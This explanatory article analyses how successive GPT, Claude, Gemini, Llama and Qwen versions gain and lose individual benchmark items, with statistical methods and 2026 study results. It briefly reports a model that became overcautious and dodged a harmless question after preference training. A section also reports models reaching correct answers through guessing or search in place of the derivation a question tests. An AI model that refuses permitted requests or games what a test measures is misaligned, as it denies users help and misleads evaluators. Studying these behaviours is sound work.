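Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on Opus in every discipline, but it also lost between 5% and 15% of the items in each. The losses were about 10% in science and 15% in technology and engineering, the two disciplines where it scored lowest. GPT-4o scored only 0.4 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo overall because gains and losses of similar size cancelled out in every discipline.

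Some of these losses were run-to-run noise. Balachandran and colleagues ran 150 MMMU items three times on each model, and GPT-4 Turbo's results differed between runs on 10.7% of them. When one of three runs differs from the other two, two of the three pairs disagree, so two runs of GPT-4 Turbo would disagree on about 7% of items. Comparing the model with itself would then show about 3.6% of items lost and as many gained. The same calculation gives under 2% for Claude 3 Opus. Noise could account for much of a 5% loss but not for most of a 15% one.

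An update can also help on one measure and hurt on another. In a test that asks for lists of books meeting a condition, GPT-4o followed the condition better than its predecessor on 26.4% of requests and worse on 17.0%, but its lists were more complete on 11.5% of requests and less complete on 20.1%. These figures count only changes of at least ten percentage points.

Balachandran and colleagues suggest several causes, including randomness, different training data and changes in the final stages of training. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the last of these by training a small model on human preferences. In one experiment, GPT-4 Turbo judged 26.5% of the model's answers worse than before the training. Some models became too cautious. When asked for the toughest questions in the world, one gave examples before the training but avoided a direct answer afterward.

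### Ten answers to every item

A tester who has only one answer from each version can't tell a real loss from chance. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) therefore used ten answers to each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro items, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. It compared two pairs of small, freely downloadable models. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6% between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and from 44.9% to 47.7% between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.

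Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology to decide which items had changed. Therapists use it to judge whether a patient's score on a questionnaire has changed by more than the questionnaire's imprecision. According to *Reliable Change Index (RCI)*, a larger change counts as reliable improvement or deterioration, depending on its direction, and a smaller one counts as no reliable change. Cacioli applied the index to items instead of patients.

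The calculation starts with each item's accuracy, the share of its ten answers that are correct. The next step measures how repeatable these accuracies are. A program splits the ten answers at random into two groups of five, checks how closely the two groups agree across all the items, and adjusts the result for the full ten answers. It does this 1,000 times and takes the median, called the reliability. For Llama 3 it was 0.973, where 1 would mean perfect repeatability. The rest is arithmetic:

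error of one version = standard deviation of the item accuracies × √(1 − reliability)

error of a change = √(old version's error² + new version's error²)

Reliable Change Index = change in the item's accuracy ÷ error of a change

For Llama 3, the standard deviation is about 0.35, which gives an error of 0.058. Llama 3.1 has an error of 0.062, so the error of a change is 0.085. An item counts as changed if its index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which for the Llama pair means a change in accuracy of more than 0.167. The limit for the Qwen pair is 0.107. Accuracy over ten answers can only change in steps of 0.1, so both limits require a change of at least two answers.

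That limit is much too low for many items. If both Llama versions have a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, their counts out of ten will differ by two or more in about 50% of comparisons, although nothing has changed. If both have a 90% chance, this will happen in 24% of comparisons. A test at the usual 5% level would need a difference of five answers for the item with a 50% chance. The limit is too low because the method averages the error over all 2,000 items, including many that are always right or always wrong. Those items have no run-to-run noise, so the average is far too small for the items in between.

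Cacioli also checked the results by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times. For Qwen, 306 items improved, just above the 299 that the shuffles exceeded only 5% of the time. The 254 losses did not exceed that limit, and Cacioli accepts that they could be due to chance.

But the shuffling probably couldn't have detected such losses anyway. Its limits are almost exactly those from tossing a coin for each changed item to decide whether it is a gain or a loss. With 560 changed items, 299 heads is about the 95th percentile. The program therefore seems to have swapped each item's ten answers as a block, which keeps the size of every change and randomizes only its direction. This check can show that gains outnumber losses, but not that any item changed by more than noise.

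The evidence that the Qwen losses were real is stronger. The changed items moved by an average of 0.77, and the overall accuracy gain was equivalent to 56 items. Together these figures imply that the average lost item fell by about seven correct answers in ten, which very rarely happens by chance alone. Qwen 3 did lose a substantial number of items that Qwen 2.5 could answer, even if the exact count of 254 depends on a poor threshold.

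The Llama results are harder to use because the study reports two conflicting totals, and neither is safe to quote. It gives 426 changed items in one place, but 321 gains and 270 losses, or 591 changes, in another. The limit of 229 from the shuffled labels fits the total of 426, but Cacioli compares it with the gains and losses from the total of 591.

Cacioli reports that Llama 3.1 lost more physics items than it gained and that Qwen 3 did the same in law, while both improved in the other three subjects. The items that changed in one family had almost no relation to those that changed in the other. Cacioli also found that items with low initial accuracy mostly improved and those with high initial accuracy mostly got worse. That pattern is weak evidence about the models, since items at 0% or 100% can move in only one direction.

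### Fifty answers to every item

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) is a stronger study that tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 items, with 50 answers to each item collected from each model at medium effort. Five hundred items came from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge, and the rest were mathematics problems and tests of following instructions.

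Xu and Wu test each item separately, so the standard for a change differs between items answered consistently and items answered erratically. They compare the two versions' correct answers out of 50 with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely such an uneven split would be if the versions were equally good at the item. They count an item as changed only if the difference is still significant after correcting for the number of items tested and accuracy moved by at least 20 points. To check how often chance alone would produce changed items, they pool each item's 100 answers, split them randomly between the two versions and repeat the whole analysis. In at least 95% of 1,000 repetitions, no items counted as changed.

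From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on SuperGPQA rose by 2.3 points, from 63.4% to 65.7%:

| Result for the item | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably improved | 41 | 8.2% |
| Reliably worse | 25 | 5.0% |
| Practically the same | 385 | 77.0% |
| Uncertain | 49 | 9.8% |

GPT-5.5 became clearly worse on 25 items while improving overall. All nine comparisons (three pairs of versions on three benchmarks) contained both reliable gains and reliable losses, including the three in which the overall score fell.

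These percentages are probably higher than they would be on a typical benchmark, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still had mixed results. In a trial of 30 MMLU-Pro items, only two had an accuracy between 10% and 90% for any of the three models, so few items had much room to change.

The study also shows that a single run reveals little about particular items. Xu and Wu picked one of the 50 answers at random for each item and model. In this sample, GPT-5.5 gained 27 items and lost 20 on SuperGPQA, much like the invented 500-item example. Across all nine comparisons, the single answers showed 175 losses. Only 87 of these were reliable losses in the full data, and on eight the new version had reliably improved. The single answers also missed more than half of the 202 reliable losses, so a list of lost items from one run is a reasonable place to start looking but a poor record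 of what changed.

### Predicting which items a new version will lose

A user who could predict negative flips could send the risky questions to the old version or to a person. Sheng and Lu tried this with six pairs of freely downloadable models on six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Five pairs were ordinary updates, but they treated the sixth, Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the jump was so large.

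Even updates that raised the score commonly lost some correct answers. On 3,000 MMLU-Pro items, Qwen 3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen 2.5, a net gain of 63 items. It got 365 of the 1,245 items that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly wrong, a negative flip rate of 29.3%, so it must have correctly answered about 428 items that Qwen 2.5 had missed. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, the same update lost only 31 of 1,196 previously correct answers, or 2.6%. The models answered the MMLU-Pro items without writing out any reasoning, which may have made those answers less stable.

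Sheng and Lu tested two kinds of warning sign. One kind comes from a single version, such as the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. The other compares the versions, such as how far the probability of the old version's answer drops in the new version. They scored each sign by how often it ranks a randomly chosen lost item as riskier than a randomly chosen kept one. A useless sign scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

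On multiple-choice questions, low confidence from the new version was the best sign, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. Comparisons between versions more often added useful information on harder mathematics and on programming. No sign was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

The high scores for confidence also depend on knowing which items the old version got right, which a user with new questions doesn't know. When Sheng and Lu included all the items, the scores on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Confidence is also low on questions that neither version can answer, and going back to the old version doesn't help with those.

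Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions to the old version in three selected cases. When they judged risk by signs that compare the two versions, this caught 27% to 31% of the negative flips but also discarded some of the new version's correct answers. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one case, stayed the same in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third, which had only 164 questions. They chose the signs after seeing the results, so a real user should expect worse results.

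Most of these signs are unavailable for GPT, Claude and Gemini. They require the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, or the numbers inside its network, and Sheng and Lu left out closed models because the models' APIs don't provide this access.

Users of closed models can still compare the two versions' labels. If each item has one correct label, the versions disagree on every negative flip. In the 500-item example, they disagree on 65 items: the 50 discordant ones and the 15 on which they give different wrong labels. If a person checks those 65 and always finds the right answer, the combined system gets 475 items right, or 95%, compared with 88% for the new version alone. But every question needs two model calls, 13% of them need a person, and the check misses the 25 items on which both versions give the same wrong label.

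### Deciding whether to replace a version

The harm from losing a question can outweigh the benefit of gaining one. People may have stopped checking answers to questions that the old version reliably got right, so new errors there can go unnoticed. Balachandran and colleagues add that a new kind of error in one part of a larger system can make the whole system worse, even if that part performs better in isolation.

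With 30 items gained and 20 lost, a ratio of 1.5, the new version is the better choice as long as a loss does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a gain does good. The ratio of reliable gains to reliable losses is 1.6 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on SuperGPQA, but only about 1.2 for Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 in Sheng and Lu's test. These ratios are uncertain. The 95% interval for the ratio of 1.5 in the 500-item example runs from about 0.9 to 2.6.

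The cost of switching also matters. A company that asks 10,000 questions a month like those in the example can expect 600 new correct answers and 400 new errors. If each new correct answer gains the company $2 and each new error costs it $2, it gains $400 a month. If each new error costs $3 instead, the monthly gain is zero. At $400 a month, the company would need 15 months to recover $6,000 spent on testing the new version and repairing prompts. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, so the provider might retire the new version before then.

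With a million questions a month and the same $2 values, the switch would pay for itself in less than a week. A two-point gain is also enough reason to switch for someone who asks a chatbot varied questions and checks the answers anyway, since they lose almost nothing by switching.

A company can test both versions on its own questions and use those gains and losses instead of the benchmark's. The questions should include some that the old version got wrong. If the company keeps only questions the old version got right, the new version can't show any gains, and even the old version would seem to get worse on a second run because some of its correct answers were lucky. Running both versions afresh avoids this.

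It's also worth rerunning the items on which the versions differ. Ten more answers from each version on 50 such items take 1,000 requests, the same number as the original test of 500 items on two versions. The tester should leave the first answers out of the new count, because they determined which items to rerun. The rerun will show which apparent losses are real, but it won't find losses that the first run missed. Questions on which an error would be serious should therefore get repeated runs from the start.

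Some losses are easy to repair. On the instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 when Xu and Wu used the strict scoring rule, but only 0.04 points below it when they ignored small formatting differences. A company could probably recover most of that loss by changing the code that reads the replies.

Fixing other losses requires new prompts. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how staff at the company Tursio run a set of test tasks on the new version, rewrite the prompts for the tasks that fail, and repeat until every task passes. They then run a wider set of tests based on current work, to guard against prompts tuned too closely to the first set. If any of these fail, they add to the first set and start again. The company's first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks.

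If the losses are mostly in one kind of question, the company can keep the old version for that kind and use the new one for everything else. In the 500-item example, choosing the right version for every question would give 460 correct answers, or 92%. The actual score will be lower, because when the old version leads by only three or four items in a subject, the lead may be luck. Testing both versions on new questions in that subject would show whether the lead is real.

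Keeping the old version works only temporarily. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications that had moved away from retired models and found that four in five did so only after the old model was no longer available. Saving the old version's answers while it still works at least preserves a record to compare with the next version.

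## What comparisons of GPT, Claude and Gemini versions have found

Five studies from 2026 tested successive versions of GPT, Claude or Gemini on the same questions. Two use fixed labels, one in a yes-or-no test on engineering requirements and the other in a multiple-choice test of six Gemini models. The other three grade open-ended answers, so they are weaker evidence about classification, but they show how much a family's scores can change from one version to the next. Most of the studies give no margin of error for the difference between two versions, but Wang's rule of thumb for paired differences gives a rough one from the scores and the number of items.

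### Yes-or-no judgments on engineering requirements

Engineering requirements state what a machine must do. A requirement that a robot arm move "quickly" is defective because it gives no speed. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten GPT and Claude versions find defects in 13 requirements for a small robot on the International Space Station. The models checked each requirement for nine types of defect, such as ambiguity or incompleteness, giving 117 yes-or-no items. Three evaluators marked the requirements separately and then agreed on an answer key, in which about 30 items are defects.

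Each version took the whole test 100 times with the same prompt. The temperature was 0.7 for versions that accept a setting and the default for the rest. These are the median results for GPT, with balanced accuracy calculated from the first two columns:

| | Defects found | False alarms | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 15% | 0.05 | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 24% | 0.43 | 62% |
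| GPT-5.1 | 27% | 20% | 0.31 | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 26% | 0.37 | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 25% | 0.30 | 53% |

In a comparison of single runs, GPT-5.5 would beat GPT-5 about one time in six. Over 100 runs, the standard error of the difference between two models' medians is below 0.02, so run-to-run noise can't explain GPT-5's lead over its successors. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 are effectively tied.

Noise from the small sample of test items is a bigger concern, because GPT-5 typically found 14 of the 30 defects and GPT-5.5 found nine, all in the same 13 requirements. Shefa and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 20 requirements that untrained students had written for a device that fetches books for wheelchair users. GPT-5 came first again with an F1 of 0.75, followed by GPT-5.1 (0.69), GPT-5.5 (0.68) and GPT-5.4 (0.58), which had come second on the first set. These results are fairly good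 evidence that GPT-5 did this task better than the later versions under these settings, but the order of the later versions depends on the requirements.

F1 also makes the models look more useful than they are. Marking every item in the first set as a defect would find all 30, with a precision of 26% and an F1 of 0.41, which only GPT-5 beat. In the second set, about 58% of the items seem to be defects, judging by GPT-5's accuracy and error rates, so the same strategy would score about 0.74. The models' F1 scores are higher on the second set partly because it has a larger share of defects.

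Claude's F1 rose with each later version in both the Opus and Sonnet lines. Opus went from 0.05 for version 4.1 to 0.13 for 4.5 and 0.40 for 4.7, while Sonnet went from 0.18 for 4.5 to 0.29 for 4.6. Opus 4.7 had about the same balanced accuracy as GPT-5, but it raised fewer false alarms (11%) and found fewer defects (33%). In 100 runs, it never spotted a requirement that the evaluators considered unnecessary.

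Temperature doesn't explain the irregular order of the GPT versions. Shefa and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at five temperatures, and its median F1 stayed between 0.32 and 0.37. The repeat run at temperature 0.7 gave almost the same F1 as the main test, but the false alarm rate fell from 26% to 22%. Noise over 100 runs wouldn't normally produce a drop that large, so something else may have changed between the two sets of runs.

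Reasoning effort is a more likely explanation. The researchers left it at each model's default, which may differ between versions, and changing effort alone shifted GPT-5.4's accuracy by 20 points in Jiang and Zhai's study. If GPT-5 reasoned longer by default than its successors, the fall in F1 may be due more to the defaults than to differences in ability.

### Correct answers reached by shortcuts

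*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines how models reach their answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry questions. One question asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until it found six with the right product. The answer was correct, but the question was meant to test a derivation from number theory. Ren and colleagues count a solution as a shortcut if guessing, searching or recall replaces the step the question is meant to test.

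They compared ten versions on 289 questions, which gave 2,577 solutions to audit. Another language model, always from outside the family under test, judged whether each solution used a shortcut:

| Versions, oldest to newest | Solutions with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

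Accuracy rose as shortcuts fell in the GPT and Gemini families. Claude followed the same pattern up to Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.8 used more shortcuts and was less accurate. The study gives no margins of error for these rates. With about 260 solutions per version, two rates need to differ by roughly six to nine percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The changes from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 to 4.7, and Opus 4.7 to 4.8 are large enough. The fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and both changes between Gemini versions could be due to chance.

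Opus 4.8's drop in accuracy on these questions also looks real. On a larger set of about 320 questions, it scored 34.0%, compared with 42.0% for Opus 4.7. The standard error of that difference is about 2.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 13 points for the drop.

In that larger comparison, the shortcut rates were 20.9% for Opus 4.7 and 38.2% for Opus 4.8, but the voting method exaggerates the gap. Three models, including Opus 4.7, judged the solutions, and none could judge its own. A shortcut by Opus 4.7 therefore counted only if both of the other judges flagged it, while a shortcut by Opus 4.8 needed only two votes out of three. The rates in the table avoid this problem because one judge marked all four Claude versions. Ren and colleagues report that the reversal appeared with every judge they tried.

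The panel of judges missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions when compared with experts' labels for 300 solutions. The true shortcut rates are probably higher than the published ones, but a judge that makes the same kinds of mistakes on every version can still detect a large change.

Changing the prompt could reverse the ranking of two model families. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 51.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 50.0%. The researchers then told the models to commit to a method, avoid shortcuts and decline to answer if they couldn't complete a derivation. Gemini's score fell to 46.7%. Claude's fell to 34.8%, and it declined to answer almost a quarter of the questions. The strict prompt also discouraged some honest solutions, since Claude's rate of correct answers without a shortcut fell from 41.2% to 33.0%.

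These questions were open-ended, and a numerical answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the answer key. Multiple-choice questions make it even easier to reach a correct answer without deriving it, because the model can test each option. Ren and colleagues don't count eliminating options as a shortcut, so their rates don't measure how often models do this on benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond.

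### Large changes behind a small average

Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GestaltBench*, tested 11 models on 2,813 images that hide something, such as an animal drawn in typed characters. Another 800 images are ordinary animal photos. Each model described each image once, at a temperature of 0.2 and with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and a program checked whether the description named the hidden thing. The table shows six of the 12 kinds of image:

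| | Images | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in typed characters | 321 | 44.5% | 0.9% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Animals in black and white patches | 306 | 85.3% | 72.9% | 79.4% | 82.4% |
| Figures in colored dots | 117 | 46.6% | 26.7% | 5.1% | 39.3% |
| Phrases split between text and its shadow | 200 | 23.5% | 28.0% | 33.5% | 20.5% |
| Mirrored text | 214 | 50.0% | 49.1% | 34.1% | 0.9% |
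| Chinese phrases with missing strokes | 105 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 41.0% | 78.1% |
| **Average of all 12 kinds** | 2,813 | 22.2% | 15.6% | 19.0% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary animal photos | 800 | 78.6% | 79.9% | 78.9% | 77.8% |

Gemini's average rose by only 2.9 points between the two Flash versions, but its score on missing strokes rose by 37 points and its score on mirrored text fell by 33. Pu and colleagues report no margins of error, but the drop from 73 correct answers on mirrored text to two is very unlikely to be due to chance. Balachandran and colleagues found that gains and losses similarly cancelled out among models from 2024.

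Even the 2.9-point rise depends on how the average is calculated. The reported figure gives each kind of image the same weight, so the 105 images with missing strokes count as much as the 576 with hidden animals. Counting every image equally is also valid, and it shows no improvement, since Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 522 hidden things and Gemini 3.5 Flash recognized 519.

The GPT results don't depend on the weighting. GPT-4o averaged 21.5% and GPT-5.1 averaged 22.2%, a difference within the standard error of about one point. The drop to 15.6% for GPT-5.5 is much larger than noise, and the number of recognized images also fell, from 650 to 449. Animals made of typed characters account for 140 of that 201-image decline.

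GPT-5.5 did as well as GPT-5.1 on ordinary photos, so a general fault in the service is unlikely. The token limit could be responsible if it includes reasoning tokens and GPT-5.5 reached it before naming the animal. Otherwise, GPT-5.5 may be worse than GPT-5.1 at recognizing a shape in a page of characters.

Exact scoring, which gives no credit for a mirrored sentence with one wrong word, may have made some changes look larger than they were. But it doesn't fully explain Gemini's loss on mirrored text, because a separate measure of how many characters it got right also fell by almost half on the Chinese half of those images.

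### Steady gains on business questions

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest run of improvements. Its 615 questions come from 238 business school cases, which describe a company's situation and ask the student to analyze it. The models wrote open answers instead of choosing fixed labels, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each answer against a list of points based on the instructor's solution. The tested models ran at temperature zero, with roughly medium effort where the service offered that setting, and could use up to 10,000 tokens for reasoning and answer combined.

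| | Points covered (95% interval) | Answers covering every point (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% (62.0 to 65.9) | 13.2% (10.7 to 15.8) |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% (78.8 to 82.4) | 32.4% (28.6 to 35.9) |
| GPT-5 | 84.9% (82.8 to 86.8) | 46.5% (42.4 to 50.6) |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% (85.8 to 88.7) | 47.6% (43.9 to 51.4) |

The steps in the first column shrink from 16.8 points to 4.2 and then 2.3. The first two are much larger than chance would be likely to produce. If the scores had come from separate sets of questions, the 95% interval for the last step would run from about −0.2 to 4.8 points. A paired analysis might exclude zero, but questions from the same case tend to be similarly difficult, which widens the true interval. For complete answers, the last step is 1.1 points and could easily be due to chance.

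Although the steps between GPT versions shrank, scores rose by about one point a month both from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.1, which took about 17 months, and from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, which took about four. Over the seven months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the gain fell to about a third of a point a month. By then the scores were close to 90%, and the test may have had little room left to show an improvement. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much smaller model, scored 88.4%.

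Imperfect grading may contribute to that ceiling. Three people with experience grading business cases marked ten of the same answers. Their scores correlated only moderately (0.54) with the automatic scores, which were 6.4 points higher on average. When Patel and colleagues tried graders from three companies, all three ranked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview in the same order. Grading errors are therefore unlikely to explain a 17-point gain, but they could matter for a two-point gain.

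### Six Gemini models on a multiple-choice test

In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, several of them at Google, tested Gemini on 428 items with four or five options each. The items formed nine subtests modelled on a standard human intelligence test. In some, the model had to choose the definition of a rare word, the reverse of a long string of digits or the missing part of a picture.

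The study calls the six models generations, but they alternate between the Flash and Pro lines. Progress is easier to judge within each line. The published accuracies on the nine subtests add up to these totals:

| | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 284 correct (66.4%) | 306 correct (71.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 351 correct (82.0%) | 371 correct (86.7%) |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 398 correct (93.0%) | 406 correct (94.9%) |

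Within each model line, each newer version scores 8 to 16 points higher than the one before it. The standard error is about two points or less, so all four gains are far more than chance would explain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's eight-item lead over 3.0 Flash could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 4.1 points.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues report that the odds of a correct answer were about 52 times as high for 3.1 Pro as for 1.5 Flash. That figure comes from a statistical model that estimates the odds for an item of a given difficulty. The odds calculated from the two versions' total scores differ by a factor of about nine. The statistical model compares every version with 1.5 Flash, so it doesn't directly test whether any version beat the one before it.

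The subtests are too small for detailed comparisons. Four have only 18 items each, and the last three models scored 100% on almost all of these. The study reports a 95% interval of 100% to 100% for such a score, but the Wilson interval for 18 out of 18 is 82% to 100%. On a pattern-completion test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored four percentage points below Gemini 3.0 Flash, a difference of two items out of 45.

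The study's main conclusion is that verbal skills improved much faster than visual ones. Two 39-item subtests present the same kind of algebra, one in words and the other in pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 24 right in words and 11 in pictures, and 2.5 Pro got 35 and 27. But 3.1 Pro closed the gap on this task, with 38 right in both.

The evidence of improvement is stronger for pictures with a missing part. Across three versions, Gemini Flash got 26, 26 and then 34 of 49 correct, and Gemini Pro got 27, 31 and then 39. Visual skill lagged behind, but Pro's rise to 80% with version 3.1 is hard to describe as stagnation.

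### Reading a release table: GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4

In its March 2026 announcement of GPT-5.4, OpenAI reported a score of 92.8% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 92.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2. OpenAI has since released newer versions. Both scores are near the top of the scale, and the gap between them is equivalent to less than one of the benchmark's 198 questions, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 is the better model.

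The score of 92.4% matches 183 correct answers, and 184 would give 92.9%, so no whole number of correct answers gives GPT-5.4's score of 92.8%. Unless OpenAI left out some items, that score must be an average over several runs, such as four runs with 735 correct answers in total.

If each version had taken the test once, the standard error of the gain would be about 1.9 points. The 95% interval would then run from −3.2 to 4.0 points, which includes both a clear decline and a clear improvement. Detecting a true gain of 0.4 points with 80% power would take about 34,000 items.

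Running both versions many times would narrow the interval. If item noise is half as large as run-to-run noise, as was typical in Wang's data, the interval could shrink to about −1.2 to 2.0 points. OpenAI still couldn't conclude that GPT-5.4 was better, but it could show that the versions were within two points of each other on similar questions.

The two percentages leave out most of what a reader needs to judge the gain:

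- the number of runs behind each score, and how much the runs varied
- how many items only GPT-5.4 got right, and how many only GPT-5.2 did
- the exact snapshots, prompt, reasoning effort and token limit
- the number of tokens each version used, and the cost
- how many replies were refusals, unreadable or cut short

The answer key also limits the comparison, since each version missed only 14 or 15 items, fewer than the number that may be invalid. GPT-5.4 scored about three points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it may well be the better model, but its GPQA Diamond score adds almost no further evidence of that.

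### Where later versions win and where the order is irregular

Later versions outperform earlier ones most reliably when they are a year or more apart. This held for the business questions and the Gemini test, and the gains can be even larger on other kinds of task. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), language models controlled a robot through the same harness. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 35.2% of attempts and Opus 5.5 in 82.8%. More reasoning raised Opus 5.5's success rate by up to 14.6 percentage points, so a difference in reasoning effort alone is unlikely to explain the 48-point gap.

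Many differences between neighboring versions are too small to interpret. On Waugh's logic puzzles, GPT-5.1 got only five more items right than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 got only five more than GPT-5.1, though two gains in a row make some improvement likely.

Noise can also produce an irregular order across versions. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested three Gemini Flash versions on 120 long agentic tasks. On the second attempt, after feedback, Gemini 3.7 Flash fully completed 19 tasks and the newer 3.8 Flash completed 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.7 Flash also had a higher average completion rate than both its predecessor and 3.8 Flash on both attempts, which is slightly better evidence that 3.8 Flash brought no improvement on these tasks.

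How versions compare sometimes depends on the set-up. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested Gemini versions on questions that require four linked facts. In one set-up, Gemini 2 Flash had an accuracy of 34.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 29.6%, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. In the other, they scored 30.8% and 29.4%, a difference that could be noise. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest in both, at about 49%.

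Three declines are too large to be explained by run-to-run noise or chance differences on a few items: GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 on engineering requirements, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 on hidden images, and Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 on hard science questions. GPT-5.5's decline on hidden images is unlikely to reflect a general loss of ability, because it had the highest accuracy (48.1%) of the 11 models in Ren and colleagues' study and beat GPT-5.4 on SuperGPQA in Xu and Wu's study.

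Different settings are the most likely explanation for the decline on requirements, because the default effort may have differed between versions. The token limit and the task itself are both plausible causes of the decline on hidden images. The near-total loss of accuracy on animals drawn in typed characters, with no loss on photos, could reflect a specific weakness, or the model may reason longest about the strangest images and run out of tokens.

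For Opus 4.8, the evidence points more toward the model than the settings. Ren and colleagues tested it in a later run than Opus 4.7 but used the same procedure, and it was less accurate and took more shortcuts. However, less reasoning could explain both changes. Settings may also have affected other results in the study. GPT-5.2 scored 19.6% on the larger set of questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 44.0%, although their scores on GPQA Diamond are within about three points of each other.

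Answer keys can also make the ranking of versions irregular, as the two logical conventions did in the syllogism study. The key for engineering requirements depends on judgments, such as how much detail makes a requirement complete. A newer version that applied a stricter standard would produce more false alarms under that key, even if many engineers agreed with its judgments.

The quickest way to separate these explanations would be to rerun the old and new versions at several effort levels, with a generous token limit. If the decline disappears at higher effort, it came from a change in settings. If it persists, reading the new version's replies to the items that only the old version got right should show whether it is misinterpreting the task, applying a different standard from the answer key, or no longer able to do the task.
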